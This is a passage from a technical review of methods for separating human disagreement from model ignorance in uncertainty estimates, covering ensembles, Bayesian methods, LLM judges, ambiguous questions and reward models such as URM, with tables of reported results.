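The loss doesn't separate the network's own error from the noise, so v includes both. More data didn't fix this. With 500 points, the ensemble's estimated ignorance on the left was lower, but it still overestimated the noise there.

Jiménez and colleagues compare each method's reported ignorance, which is a variance, with its average bias, which is in different units. Squaring the average bias makes them comparable:

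| Method | Reported ignorance, 100 points | Squared average bias, 100 points | Reported ignorance, 500 points | Squared average bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.072 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
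| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.017 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 | 0.487 | 0.013 |

Dropout switches off random parts of one network, and the last three methods approximate Bayesian inference over a network's weights. The first five methods all reported less ignorance than their bias alone would justify. With 100 points, the variance among the 200 reference networks was 0.041. The first five methods reported at most 22 percent of that, and the last two reported at least 50 times that. The paper attributes the high Bayesian estimates to a failure to learn the curve, but it also says that all the methods fall below the reference, which its own figures contradict. The evidence better supports the claim that the estimates are unreliable than the claim that they are always too low.

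### One wrong answer shared by every member

The same thing can happen with votes. Suppose 90 percent of people would approve of a response, but every member of an ensemble forecasts 50 percent. The forecasts are identical, so the mutual information is zero and the standard split attributes the whole bit of uncertainty to human disagreement. The true disagreement is the entropy of a 90 percent chance, which is 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits are ignorance, because they are the extra loss from forecasting 50 percent instead of 90, which a better model would remove.

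| | Reported | True |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, entropy | 1 | 0.47 |
| Ignorance, entropy | 0 | 0.53 |
| Disagreement, variance | 1 | 0.36 |
| Ignorance, variance | 0 | 0.64 |

In the variance rows, approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1. The true mean is then 0.8 and the predicted mean is 0, so the squared error is 0.64. Adding this to the true variance of 0.36 gives the reported value of 1.

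Adding more members with the same error wouldn't help, but collecting votes would. Ten people would give nine approvals on average, while a response that divided people evenly would get nine or more only about 1 percent of the time. But a developer who collects votes only where the reported ignorance is high would never collect them here.

### Which part of the variance an ensemble catches

Members of an ordinary ensemble are all trained on the same data, so they can differ only through randomness in training. On the simulated curve, the ensemble's estimate of ignorance was close to the part of the reference variance due to that randomness and well below the total. Training each member on a random 60 percent of the data should add some variation due to the data, but the estimates were still too low.

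Jiménez and colleagues repeated the comparison on the task of predicting trip duration from records of 1.2 million New York taxi trips. They divided the trips into 100 separate datasets and trained five networks on each. The reference variance averaged 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from training and 0.0033 from the choice of data. An ensemble's estimate was 0.0083. Its estimates were below the reference variance for about 80 percent of test trips according to the paper's text, or 70 percent according to a figure caption.

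Whether that makes the ensemble overconfident depends on which prediction is being judged. The reference variance describes a single network, but developers usually use the average of the ensemble. Huang and colleagues showed that averaging K networks divides the training component by K and leaves the data component unchanged. For ten networks, the taxi figures give 0.0033 + 0.0096/10, or about 0.0043, which is half of the ensemble's own estimate. That estimate mostly reflects training variation, which averaging reduces, and leaves out the data variation, which more trips would reduce.

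The taxi data support the finding about bias less clearly. The ensemble's average noise estimate was 0.1222, against a reference of 0.1218, but the reference came from similar networks trained on all the trips, so the comparison would miss any error they share. The gap between the estimate and the reference was larger in regions where the network's predictions were worse.

### Allowing for lucky guesses

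Measuring ignorance by the distance from one true curve has a drawback. A model with almost no data may land on the truth by chance, and it would then count as having no ignorance. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoid this by starting from a distribution of possible truths and updating it on the training data. They define ignorance as the model's expected excess loss across the truths that remain plausible. With squared error, this is

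ignorance = variance of the plausible truths + (their average − the model's prediction)²

The squared term covers the error that an ensemble's members share. Wizgall and colleagues kept the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outputs themselves, creating 312 tasks with known answers. Across 17 methods, rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 with the true ignorance and from 0.42 to 0.86 with the true noise. An evidential network was one of the two worst methods. Every method tracked the variance of the plausible truths better than the full ignorance, so the failure to capture bias isn't limited to one difficult curve.

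One partial remedy was to make networks preserve distances between inputs in their internal representation. Without this constraint, a network can represent an unfamiliar input almost exactly like a familiar one. The constraint raised the correlation between estimated and true ignorance by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that estimate ignorance from a single network's representation, but had no effect on ensembles. Credal sets based on counts of nearby evidence depend on the same kind of distance, so they may benefit too.

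The study also casts doubt on out-of-distribution detection as a test of ignorance. Methods trained on white wines had to pick out red ones using the ignorance they reported. The ranking of the methods closely matched the main results when the red wines were far from the training data. When the researchers compared only red and white wines at similar distances from that data, the match largely disappeared, and ensembles ranked first even though other methods tracked the true ignorance better.

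### Several quantities under two names

Checking an uncertainty estimate in a simulation requires a definition of the correct value. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, researchers haven't agreed on one. They have used "aleatoric" for the spread of the training data, the spread of the evaluation data, the uncertainty a model would still have with unlimited data, and the average entropy of its current forecasts. They have used "epistemic" for the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, uncertainty about a network's weights, and mutual information. The definitions of each term agree only in special cases.

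The paper instead defines uncertainty as expected loss, which depends on the decision to be made. If an evaluator must guess whether the next person will approve of a response, and a wrong guess has a loss of 1, its uncertainty is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is its forecast probability of approval. This is 0.5 for both S, the evenly split response, and U, the unfamiliar poem. How much of this uncertainty more data would remove depends on which data arrive and how the evaluator learns from them. If its belief about U is the flat distribution Beta(1, 1), the expected loss would fall to 0.33 after one vote on the poem, 0.27 after ten votes, and 0.25 after unlimited votes.

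Mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove. For U it is 0.28 bits, averaged over all the approval rates the evaluator considers possible. Unlimited votes will remove the whole bit of uncertainty if everyone turns out to like the poem, and none of it if people turn out to be evenly split. In the paper's simulations, mutual information was a poor estimate of the eventual reduction when data were scarce, even though the models were simple enough for exact Bayesian learning, so approximate training can't be the only cause.

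Mutual information has still been useful for choosing which data to label next. In the paper's comparison, choosing data by mutual information led to better models than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy better estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty. The suggested explanation is that mutual information better tracks what the next label would reveal about the model's parameters. This supports using mutual information to choose the next response to label, but gives little reason to trust its size as a forecast of what a large labeling effort would achieve.

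### Conflict or ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object to mutual information on different grounds. They list properties that a measure of ignorance should have and show that mutual information lacks several. One is that the measure should be highest when the evaluator knows nothing, a state usually represented by the flat distribution. Mutual information is only 0.28 bits for the flat distribution, but it reaches its maximum of 1 bit for a belief that puts half its weight on 0 and half on 1. An evaluator with the second belief knows that people agree. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between candidate answers.

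*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a separate paper about chatbots, uses the same example to show how far definitions diverge. Researchers who equate ignorance with conflict call the two-point belief maximally ignorant, while those who count the remaining candidates call it almost minimally ignorant. The high value seems right for deciding whether to collect a vote, because a single vote would settle which of the two candidates is correct, but it overstates the evaluator's ignorance.

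Another property is that shifting a belief without changing its spread should leave ignorance unchanged. Wimmer and colleagues report 0.04 bits of ignorance for a belief spread evenly from 30 to 70 percent approval and 0.08 for one from 45 to 85 percent. An exact calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the violation exists but is smaller than reported. It grows near certainty, with 0.068 bits of ignorance for the range from 60 to 100 percent.

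Adding ignorance and disagreement to get total uncertainty is also suspect. An evaluator that knows nothing should have the highest possible total uncertainty and the highest possible ignorance. If both are on the same scale, subtracting ignorance from the total leaves zero for disagreement, although people may disagree a lot. Wimmer and colleagues therefore suggest treating the remainder as at best a lower bound on disagreement. In their experiments with images, estimated disagreement also fell as training data increased in three of four cases, although the noise in the data hadn't changed. When they shrank images of handwritten digits to three pixels by three, an ensemble's accuracy fell sharply but its estimated ignorance stayed very low.

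### The case for keeping the distinction

Defenders of the standard split can first argue that counting bias as aleatoric isn't a mistake. Kirchhof and colleagues explain that some researchers classify any error that remains after unlimited data as aleatoric, including error from a model that is too simple. But under that definition, "aleatoric" no longer means disagreement among people, and a developer who reads it as disagreement will still think that a response with 90 percent approval divides people evenly.

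Kirchhof and colleagues themselves want to keep the two terms, especially for choosing training data, as long as researchers say exactly what they mean by them. The distinction may also be easier to estimate than critics suggest. Critics often object that the two estimates are highly correlated on real data, but some correlation is genuine. In the tasks of Wizgall and colleagues, true noise and the variance of the plausible truths had an average correlation of 0.42. An ordinary ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more correlated than the true quantities. When the definition of ignorance included bias, the estimates were somewhat too correlated.

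Another defense is to stop deriving both numbers from one set of forecasts. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a network, one to predict reducible errors and one to predict persistent ambiguity in the labels. This substantially lowered the correlation between the estimates across five benchmarks. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested whether such a separation is useful in models that predict human-readable features before giving an answer. When researchers used the two scores to choose which features to correct by hand, each score led to different choices. The approach is promising because each estimate has its own target, but an evaluator would need something like repeated votes to supply the target for ambiguity.

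Hoarau proposes testing existing estimates with epistemic calibration, which can be restated in terms of variance. Across all responses for which an ensemble's members give the same set of forecasts, the average squared gap between those forecasts and the observed share of approvals must equal the variance of the forecasts.

Suppose every member of the ensemble forecasts 50 percent approval for a group of responses. If the true approval rate is 90 percent for all of them, the squared gap between forecast and truth is 0.16 while the variance is zero, so the test detects the error. But the ensemble still passes in the unanimous world, where errors in opposite directions cancel. Hoarau replies to Jiménez and colleagues that bias makes ignorance impossible to estimate globally, but a calibrated model can be trusted locally. "Locally" has to mean on average over responses that the model treats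 alike, and that average may hide the errors that matter.

The test still distinguishes between methods in practice. On CIFAR-10 photographs recast as yes-or-no questions, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network did well and random forests did worst. Large ensembles are harder to test because the number of possible combinations of forecasts grows quickly with the number of members, so most groups are empty.

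### From simulated curves to real evaluators

The simulation proves that the split can fail badly under simple conditions, but it doesn't show how often the split fails for evaluators. Jiménez and colleagues argue that if estimates are unreliable on a one-dimensional curve, there is little hope for modern high-dimensional data. That inference is hasty, because they chose a curve with a region that would be hard for their networks to fit, and a different network might fit it well.

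The mechanism also differs in reward models trained on votes. The simulated networks have a separate output for noise, so their errors can show up as extra noise. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between two scores also determines the noise in the vote, so an error in the scores can make people look more or less divided than they are. Reward models with the same pretrained starting point may also share errors more often, but these simulations don't measure that because their networks start from independent random weights.

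Even a carefully built benchmark has to assume which truths are plausible. Wizgall and colleagues found that methods did better when the benchmark's assumed distribution resembled their own, though the best and worst methods stayed the same. Nobody has a comparable distribution for how human approval depends on a piece of text. A simulated input also has a single true noise level, while a response's approval rate depends on who judges it, and paid annotators may divide differently from the people who will use the chatbot.

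## Tests against recorded human disagreement

When many people have labeled the same item, their votes give a measure of disagreement to compare with an estimate. If 70 of 100 annotators say that one sentence implies another and 30 say it doesn't, the entropy of the split is 0.88 bits. A good estimate of disagreement should be higher for items whose votes are more evenly split. Researchers usually check this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates and the votes rank the items in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Rank correlation compares only the order, so estimates that are ten times too large for every item could still score 1.

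Annotators leave no comparable record of an evaluator's ignorance. Researchers usually give the model corrupted or unfamiliar inputs instead, such as blurred photographs, and check whether its ignorance score rises. This is a weak substitute because a method can be good at detecting unusual inputs without tracking the true ignorance, as the wine experiment in the previous section showed.

### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

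*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compares nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and eighteen of them on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Twelve of the methods, including ensembles, dropout and two kinds of evidential network, produce a second-order distribution. For these twelve, the paper uses the standard formula to split the entropy of each forecast into disagreement and ignorance.

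The two estimates ranked the images in nearly the same order. Their rank correlation on ImageNet was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. A different decomposition formula gave similar results.

Some of this correlation arises because neither term can be negative and the two add up to the total, so both must be near zero for any image that the model classifies with near certainty. Some of it also reflects a real relationship, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet's training data and models have learned less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this relationship accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. The true figure may be higher, since they calculated it from annotators' votes and noise in the votes weakens any correlation with them, but 0.45 is far below 0.78. In the simulated tasks of Wizgall and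 colleagues, an ensemble's two estimates were no more correlated than the true quantities, but that defense of the standard split doesn't seem to work on ImageNet.

The researchers measured disagreement using a version of ImageNet's test images that several annotators had relabeled. Almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46 with the entropy of those labels, and none stood out. These figures are weak evidence about the decomposition, because the researchers represented each method by whichever of up to fourteen summary scores worked best, and that was often not the score that theory recommends.

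The exception was the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far the model's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images. It detected corrupted images best, and its scores were uncorrelated with annotators' disagreement, as a measure of ignorance should ideally be. It was the only method tuned on images with the same level of corruption, which gave it an unfair advantage in detection, and its lead vanished at the next level. Still, its scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with the entropy of an ordinary classifier. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore suggest combining two separate estimators, one for each kind of uncertainty, instead of splitting one distribution in two.

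Their results also show that the rankings of methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet differed substantially on nine of thirteen tasks. Much of the evidence for evidential networks and credal sets comes from CIFAR-10's small photographs, so it may not apply to larger ones.

### Faces that people read differently

In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) tested the standard split between disagreement and ignorance on FER+, the collection of faces with ten judgments each. They trained an ensemble of five image models on the majority label for each face, then measured human disagreement as the share of annotators who hadn't chosen the most popular emotion. This share had a rank correlation of 0.657 with the ensemble's disagreement estimate and 0.586 with its ignorance estimate. The difference is statistically clear with 3,563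 test faces, but small for two scores meant to measure different things.

The order reversed for detecting corrupted faces, with an average score of 0.599 for ignorance and 0.587 for disagreement, where 0.5 is chance. The two estimates were nearly interchangeable on both tests.

The researchers argue that the split is still useful for deciding how to handle a face. Their system rejects faces with high ignorance and reports an ambiguous reading for those with high disagreement alone. They tested it on an equal mix of clean and corrupted images, with the threshold set to reject 70 percent of the corrupted ones. Filtering by the ignorance score kept 18.0 percent of the ambiguous clean faces, compared with 9.8 percent when filtering by a single model's ordinary confidence.

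Both scores did worse than chance, although Inoshita and Ueno present the result as a 1.8-fold improvement. Rejecting 70 percent of all images at random would have kept 30 percent of the ambiguous faces. The scores kept fewer because they tended to be higher for clean faces that people disagreed about than for corrupted ones. The paper's summary figures for this task, 0.424 and 0.376, are also below the chance level of 0.5. An evaluator that used such a score to set aside unfamiliar responses would mostly set aside divisive ones.

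The ignorance estimate did better on obviously out-of-place inputs, scoring 0.754 on 176 images without a face. It scored only 0.538 on faces from another dataset. The researchers thought it was sensible for the estimate not to react to such a mild change, but the ensemble's accuracy fell from 86 percent to about 71 percent on those faces, so there was probably some ignorance to detect.

### Training on annotators' answers

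The highest correlation with annotators comes from a model that learns directly from their answers. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* describes a system that first predicts features of a restaurant review, such as whether the food was good, and then predicts the rating. Five small networks each forecast every feature. The lowest and highest forecasts form a credal interval, and the variance among them is the ignorance score. The disagreement score comes from a separate output. The researchers trained that output in several ways and compared the results with the annotators' answers:

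| Training signal for the disagreement score | Rank correlation with annotators |
|---|---|
| None (no separate output) | 0.356 |
| Entropy, without annotators' answers | 0.412 |
| Gaussian loss, without annotators' answers | 0.523 |
| Annotators' answers | 0.785 |

The disagreement score does not use the credal interval. Increasing the number of small networks from three to fifteen raised the correlation between the ignorance score and actual errors from 0.189 to 0.312, but the disagreement score's correlation stayed at about 0.78. The improvement from 0.356 to 0.785 is therefore due to the labels and the output trained on them.

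It is less clear that the 0.785 correlation measures disagreement. The correlation is with the share of annotators who answered "unknown" when asked about a feature, and 52 percent of all labels were "unknown." If a review never mentions noise and every annotator answers "unknown," they agree completely, yet that share is at its maximum. The correlation was highest for noise level, at 0.83, where 76 percent of answers were "unknown," and lowest for food, at 0.72, where 25 percent were. The score may largely detect whether the review mentions the feature.

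On two other datasets with several annotators per item, the correlation was 0.463 for hateful posts and 0.198 for emotional comments. The best alternatives reached 0.271 and 0.118, so training on annotators' answers also helped there, but less.

### A judge, a pool of experts and a belief about the pool

The studies so far concern classifiers. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, studies an evaluator, a language-model judge that stands in for a pool of human experts. The aim is to find the items on which the judge's ignorance is greatest, so that experts can label them.

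Lail's model has three levels. The lowest is a single annotator, who may not always give the same answer and so has a probability for each label. The middle level is the pool of annotators. The chance that a randomly chosen annotator gives a certain label is the average of the annotators' probabilities, weighted by how common each annotator is. Disagreement is the entropy of this pooled distribution. The top level is a belief about the pooled distribution, which nobody observes directly, and ignorance is the uncertainty in that belief.

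The belief is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

λ × (the judge's forecast) + (the counts of the labels collected so far)

The trust weight λ is the number of labels the judge's forecast is worth. If the judge forecasts 70 percent approval and λ is 5, the forecast counts as 3.5 approvals and 1.5 disapprovals. If ten experts then vote and split evenly, the belief becomes Beta(8.5, 6.5), with a mean of 57 percent. If λ were 100, the same votes would only move the mean from 70 to 68 percent.

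A small regression sets λ for each item. Its inputs include the judge's stated confidence, how much the judge's forecast changes when the prompt is reworded, how many labels the item already has, and how similar the item is to labeled ones. The regression is fitted to maximize the likelihood of the collected labels.

This fit needs items with at least two labels. If the judge forecasts 50 percent, the model gives a single vote a 50 percent chance of being an approval whatever λ is, so single votes can't be used to estimate trust. The chance that two votes agree does depend on λ. It is (λ/2 + 1)/(λ + 1), which is 58 percent for λ = 5, close to 100 percent for a tiny λ and close to 50 percent for a huge one. Fitting to pairs of votes would therefore move λ toward zero in the unanimous world and toward infinity in the split world. This is consistent with the earlier proof that repeated labels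 are needed to distinguish the two worlds.

The model also shows why total entropy is a poor guide to where labels are needed. Give S and U the same forecast of 50 percent and the same trust of 5. S has a thousand evenly split votes and U has none, so the beliefs are Beta(502.5, 502.5) and Beta(2.5, 2.5). The total entropy is 1 bit for both. With a forecast approval rate of q and total evidence M (trust plus votes), the expected reduction in squared error from one more vote is

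q(1 − q)/(M + 1)²

This is about 28,000 times larger for U than for S.

For numerical scores, Lail divides the variance into three parts: how much one annotator's rating would vary if they rated the item again, how much annotators' settled opinions differ, and the evaluator's uncertainty about the average opinion. One rating per annotator isn't enough to separate the first two, so Lail combines them. In a Gaussian reward model, some of what looks like disagreement may therefore be inconsistency within each person.

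### Dice and sentence pairs

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, with each roll representing one expert's vote. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Some descriptions gave no information about the die's bias, while others gave nearly all of it. Lail also gave the method the results of between zero and ten actual rolls.

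The two estimates distinguished disagreement from ignorance well. The disagreement estimate had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the true entropy of the die and −0.12 with the error in the estimated probabilities. The ignorance estimate had correlations of 0.08 and 0.66, respectively. However, the regression's inputs included how informative each description was, and a developer would rarely have such a clean signal.

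The judge's stated confidence did not track its accuracy. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the description contained only the fact that the die was weighted, although the judge's errors were almost equally large in both cases. When the description contained nearly all the information and the judge was almost exactly right, its confidence averaged 15.

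The second test used 3,113 ChaosNLI sentence pairs, with 100 annotators each. Lail used half of each pair's labels for fitting and for simulated purchases, and the other half to measure the remaining error. Each rule chose a tenth of the pairs to send to experts. The table shows how much total error the new labels removed:

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest estimated ignorance (mutual information) | 15.0 |
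| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Highest expected value of one more label | 12.7 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's forecast | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing by ignorance removed 83 percent more error than choosing by entropy, which did no better than chance. But counting labels worked about as well as estimating ignorance; the difference was 0.7, with an interval from −6.3 to 7.1. Lail had planned to base the main comparison on the expected value of one more label, but that rule's advantage over entropy was inconclusive.

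The tie occurred because the fitted trust was nearly the same for every pair, at about five labels. The ranking therefore mostly reflected how many labels each pair already had, which Lail had deliberately varied from zero to ten. The experiment is good evidence against sending experts the items with the highest entropy, but it hardly tests whether the method can identify items the judge doesn't understand. Lail says no public dataset has both many labels per item and enough variation in how familiar the items are to the judge.

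Simulations suggest what to expect from such a dataset. When the judge's reliability varied between items and the model's assumptions were true, choosing by entropy was almost as bad as choosing at random, while choosing by ignorance was nearly optimal. When the assumptions were false, choosing by ignorance usually beat choosing by entropy by about 50 percentage points of the best possible result. This advantage fell to 3.6 points when the judge's reliability varied but its stated confidence didn't reflect this. Adding a moderately good measure of familiarity that didn't come from the judge raised it to 23.5 points. An evaluator that is confidently wrong about the poem in an unseen language also gives no sign that it is unreliable, so a measure of similarity to labeled data seems more promising than anything the judge reports about itself.

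Mutual information can also do much worse than random selection when used to choose training data. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, used it to pick Reddit comments for training an emotion classifier. After twenty rounds of 500 comments, the classifier's accuracy ranged from 8 to 30 percent across three runs, compared with about 46 percent when they chose comments by entropy and 45 percent when they chose at random. They attribute the failure to mutual information selecting too many comments with rare emotions. This result doesn't contradict Lail's, because Lail was correcting individual items, not retraining a model.

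### Questions with several right answers

Uncertainty about an answer can also come from the question. AmbigQA is a dataset of questions that people have asked. According to *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026), it provides a rewritten question and answer for each reading of an ambiguous question. For example, "anagram" and "dyslexia" are both acceptable answers to a question about what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word. The annotations show whether a question is ambiguous, but not which words make it so.

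If a language model has learned both correct answers to a question and gives each half the time, its answers have an entropy of 1 bit. A model that has learned neither and alternates between two wrong answers also has an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy therefore doesn't distinguish the two models, just as a single Gaussian doesn't distinguish S from U.

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024), in *MAQA*, measured how much this matters. They wrote or adapted 2,042 questions that are perfectly clear but have several correct answers, such as who the judges were in the first season of a television show. They then tested how well various uncertainty scores could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The results for Llama 3 8B on factual questions, next to those on AmbigQA, were:

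| Uncertainty score | Factual, one answer | Factual, several answers | AmbigQA, one answer | AmbigQA, several answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest word probability | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Entropy of the next word | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Consistency of five responses | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Scores based on word probabilities got much worse when a factual question had several answers, but barely changed on AmbigQA. Yang and colleagues attribute the AmbigQA result to models usually answering only one reading of an ambiguous question. Consistency held up everywhere, falling only from 0.787 to 0.781 on average across five models and three kinds of task. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are dated.

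The success of consistency depends on the prompt having asked for all the answers. There was one correct list, and a model that knew it could return it each time, so failing to repeat it was a sign of ignorance. If the prompt had asked for just one answer, a well-informed model could have named a different judge each time and looked inconsistent.

That is closer to the setting of *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026). They found that errors became much more common as uncertainty rose on questions with little ambiguity, but that the error rate was similar at low and high uncertainty on highly ambiguous questions. They also report a 2025 proof by Tomov and colleagues that consistency and ensemble scores are guaranteed to track ignorance only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty.

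Their remedy is to train a second model on ambiguity labels to recognize ambiguous questions, and to use its output when interpreting the uncertainty score. They measured how well the resulting score could be used to choose which answers to withhold, with 0 for a random choice and 1 for a perfect one. For Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, the result for semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before calculating their entropy, rose from 0.421 to 0.513. When the system could use six uncertainty scores together, the gain was much smaller, from 0.555 to 0.571.

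Knowing about ambiguity probably doesn't explain all of the gain. Semantic entropy reached only 0.471 when the true ambiguity labels replaced the predicted ones. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a predicted probability of ambiguity is more informative than a yes-or-no label. The second model may instead have learned something about which questions are hard. On TriviaQA, for instance, predicted ambiguity raised the result for a score meant to isolate ignorance from 0.204 to 0.568, while the dataset's own ambiguity labels left it at 0.196. Those labels came from a language model and may be unreliable, but if recognizing ambiguity explained such a large increase, they would probably have helped too.

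### Asking for clarification

Another approach is to remove the ambiguity and see how much uncertainty is left. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, generate several clarifications of a question, such as which country "the president of this country" refers to, and have the same model answer each clarified version. The total entropy then splits as

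total entropy = mutual information between answer and clarification + average entropy after clarification

This is the formula used for ensembles, but its terms have swapped roles. Mutual information counts as ignorance in an ensemble, but here it counts as ambiguity because it comes from differences between readings of the question. Suppose a question has two equally likely readings. If the model assigns all its probability to a different answer under each reading, there is one bit of uncertainty, and all of it is ambiguity. There is also one bit if the model splits its probability equally between the same two answers under both readings, but clarifying the question would not reduce it.

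The method needs no additional training or labels. Hou and colleagues developed it partly because their attempt to imitate an ensemble through prompting had failed. When they gave ChatGPT different sets of worked examples and treated the resulting predictions as ensemble members, the estimated disagreement was almost the same for ambiguous and unambiguous AmbigQA questions.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty left after clarification is ignorance only if the unclear question was the sole source of legitimate variation. Yang and colleagues give an example that fails this condition. A question asking for renewable energy sources has several right answers, and no clarification would reduce them to one.

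Clarifying a question can also reduce uncertainty attributed to a lack of knowledge. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sorts uncertain answers by cause and then measures how uncertainty changes when the question is clarified. For Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, uncertainty fell by 37 percent where the diagnosis was an ambiguous question and by 24 percent where it was a gap in knowledge. The larger drop for ambiguous questions is expected, but a clarification that only removed ambiguity should have had little effect on uncertainty caused by gaps in knowledge. Either many of the diagnoses were wrong, or the clarifications also contained hints about the answer.

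Clarification could help evaluators with disagreement that comes from unclear prompts. Differences in taste are harder to handle, because two people can understand a question about necklaces the same way and still prefer different answers. A developer could perhaps describe the reader instead of the question, for example as someone who wants a short answer, and count the differences between readers as disagreement. The developer would then need to know which kinds of readers exist and how common they are, which is what repeated votes provide.

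### Labels or representation?

The credal concept model suggests that training on annotators' answers matters more than how a model represents its uncertainty, but the two emotion studies complicate this. In the face study, a model trained on the full vote shares had a rank correlation of 0.671 with annotators' disagreement, barely above the 0.657 of the ensemble trained on majority labels. In their study of Reddit comments, Inoshita and Ueno trained four methods both ways, and all four did better with majority labels:

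| Method | Trained on majority labels | Trained on vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.273 | 0.209 |
| Dropout | 0.308 | 0.250 |
| Ensemble | 0.359 | 0.290 |
| Bayesian sampling | 0.556 | 0.489 |

Here the choice of method made more difference than the labels did. But these correlations are between averages for 23 emotions, so they don't measure anything about individual comments. They are also very imprecise. The interval for the highest correlation runs from 0.14 to 0.84, and on the test set that correlation fell to 0.417.

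The advantage of Bayesian sampling also looks fragile when measured by the distance between a model's forecasts and the annotators' vote shares. With vote-share training, this distance was 0.490 for Bayesian sampling and 0.528 for the ensemble. Using a single constant to make the ensemble's forecasts more confident reduced its distance to 0.470. The same kind of adjustment made the Bayesian method's forecasts less confident and raised its distance to 0.528. So the Bayesian method seems to have been ahead mainly because its forecasts were more confident, which a developer can achieve much more easily by adjusting a constant.

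Majority labels can reveal disagreement when similar items get different labels. If people are almost evenly split between anger and disgust on a certain kind of face, the majority will choose "anger" for some of these faces and "disgust" for others, and a network that can't tell these faces apart will learn to give probability to both labels. Majority labels hide disagreement when the same side wins every time. If 60 percent of people prefer the longer answer in every pair of a certain kind, the majority always picks the longer answer, and the network learns to forecast that verdict with certainty. The verdicts don't record that the other 40 percent disagreed, so no ensemble, evidential network or credal set trained on them can recover that disagreement.

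Single votes would at least preserve the 60 percent, and repeated votes would also show that it came from disagreement. Preference datasets that publish only a majority verdict therefore discard information that was already collected. Keeping the individual votes would probably improve estimates of disagreement more than replacing the Gaussian would.

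## Experiments on reward models

Few experiments have checked a reward model's uncertainty against recorded votes. Researchers more often test whether the uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, or whether using it in training improves the resulting chatbot. A reward model can pass both tests even if its uncertainty estimate doesn't separate disagreement among voters from the model's own ignorance.

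### URM and its ensemble

Lou and colleagues followed the common scheme closely, with a Gaussian for disagreement and an ensemble for ignorance. Their Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) starts from an existing reward model with eight billion parameters. A new final layer outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several qualities, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The reward is a weighted sum of the qualities, and the sum of their variances measures disagreement. URM learns from HelpSteer2 ratings, which give it the scale that Gaussian models trained only on comparisons lack.

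They tried two training losses. The first is the usual Gaussian likelihood, which counts the model's own errors as noise. The second draws a random score from the predicted Gaussian and penalizes its squared distance from the actual rating. For a predicted mean m, a standard deviation s and a rating R, the average penalty is

(m − R)² + s²

The second term is smallest when the standard deviation s is 0 for every response, however much the raters disagreed. Lou and colleagues derive the same result and report that s shrank to about 0.01 in practice. They conclude that s no longer describes human preferences and is more an indicator of the model's confidence and familiarity with the input. The formula gives this interpretation little support. s might stay larger on inputs unlike the training data, because training has reduced it less there. But longer training would shrink s further without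 teaching the model anything about what people prefer.

The second loss nevertheless produced more accurate reward models. On RewardBench, they scored 92.9 percent against 91.7 for the likelihood loss with one starting model, and 89.9 against 87.6 with another. Lou and colleagues suggest that the random draws make the model more robust. A variance can therefore improve accuracy without measuring uncertainty. Lou and colleagues used the likelihood loss in their experiments on uncertainty.

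Even that version may have had little disagreement to learn from. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original release of HelpSteer2 contained only ratings aggregated across annotators and left out items with high disagreement. Lou and colleagues probably used that release.
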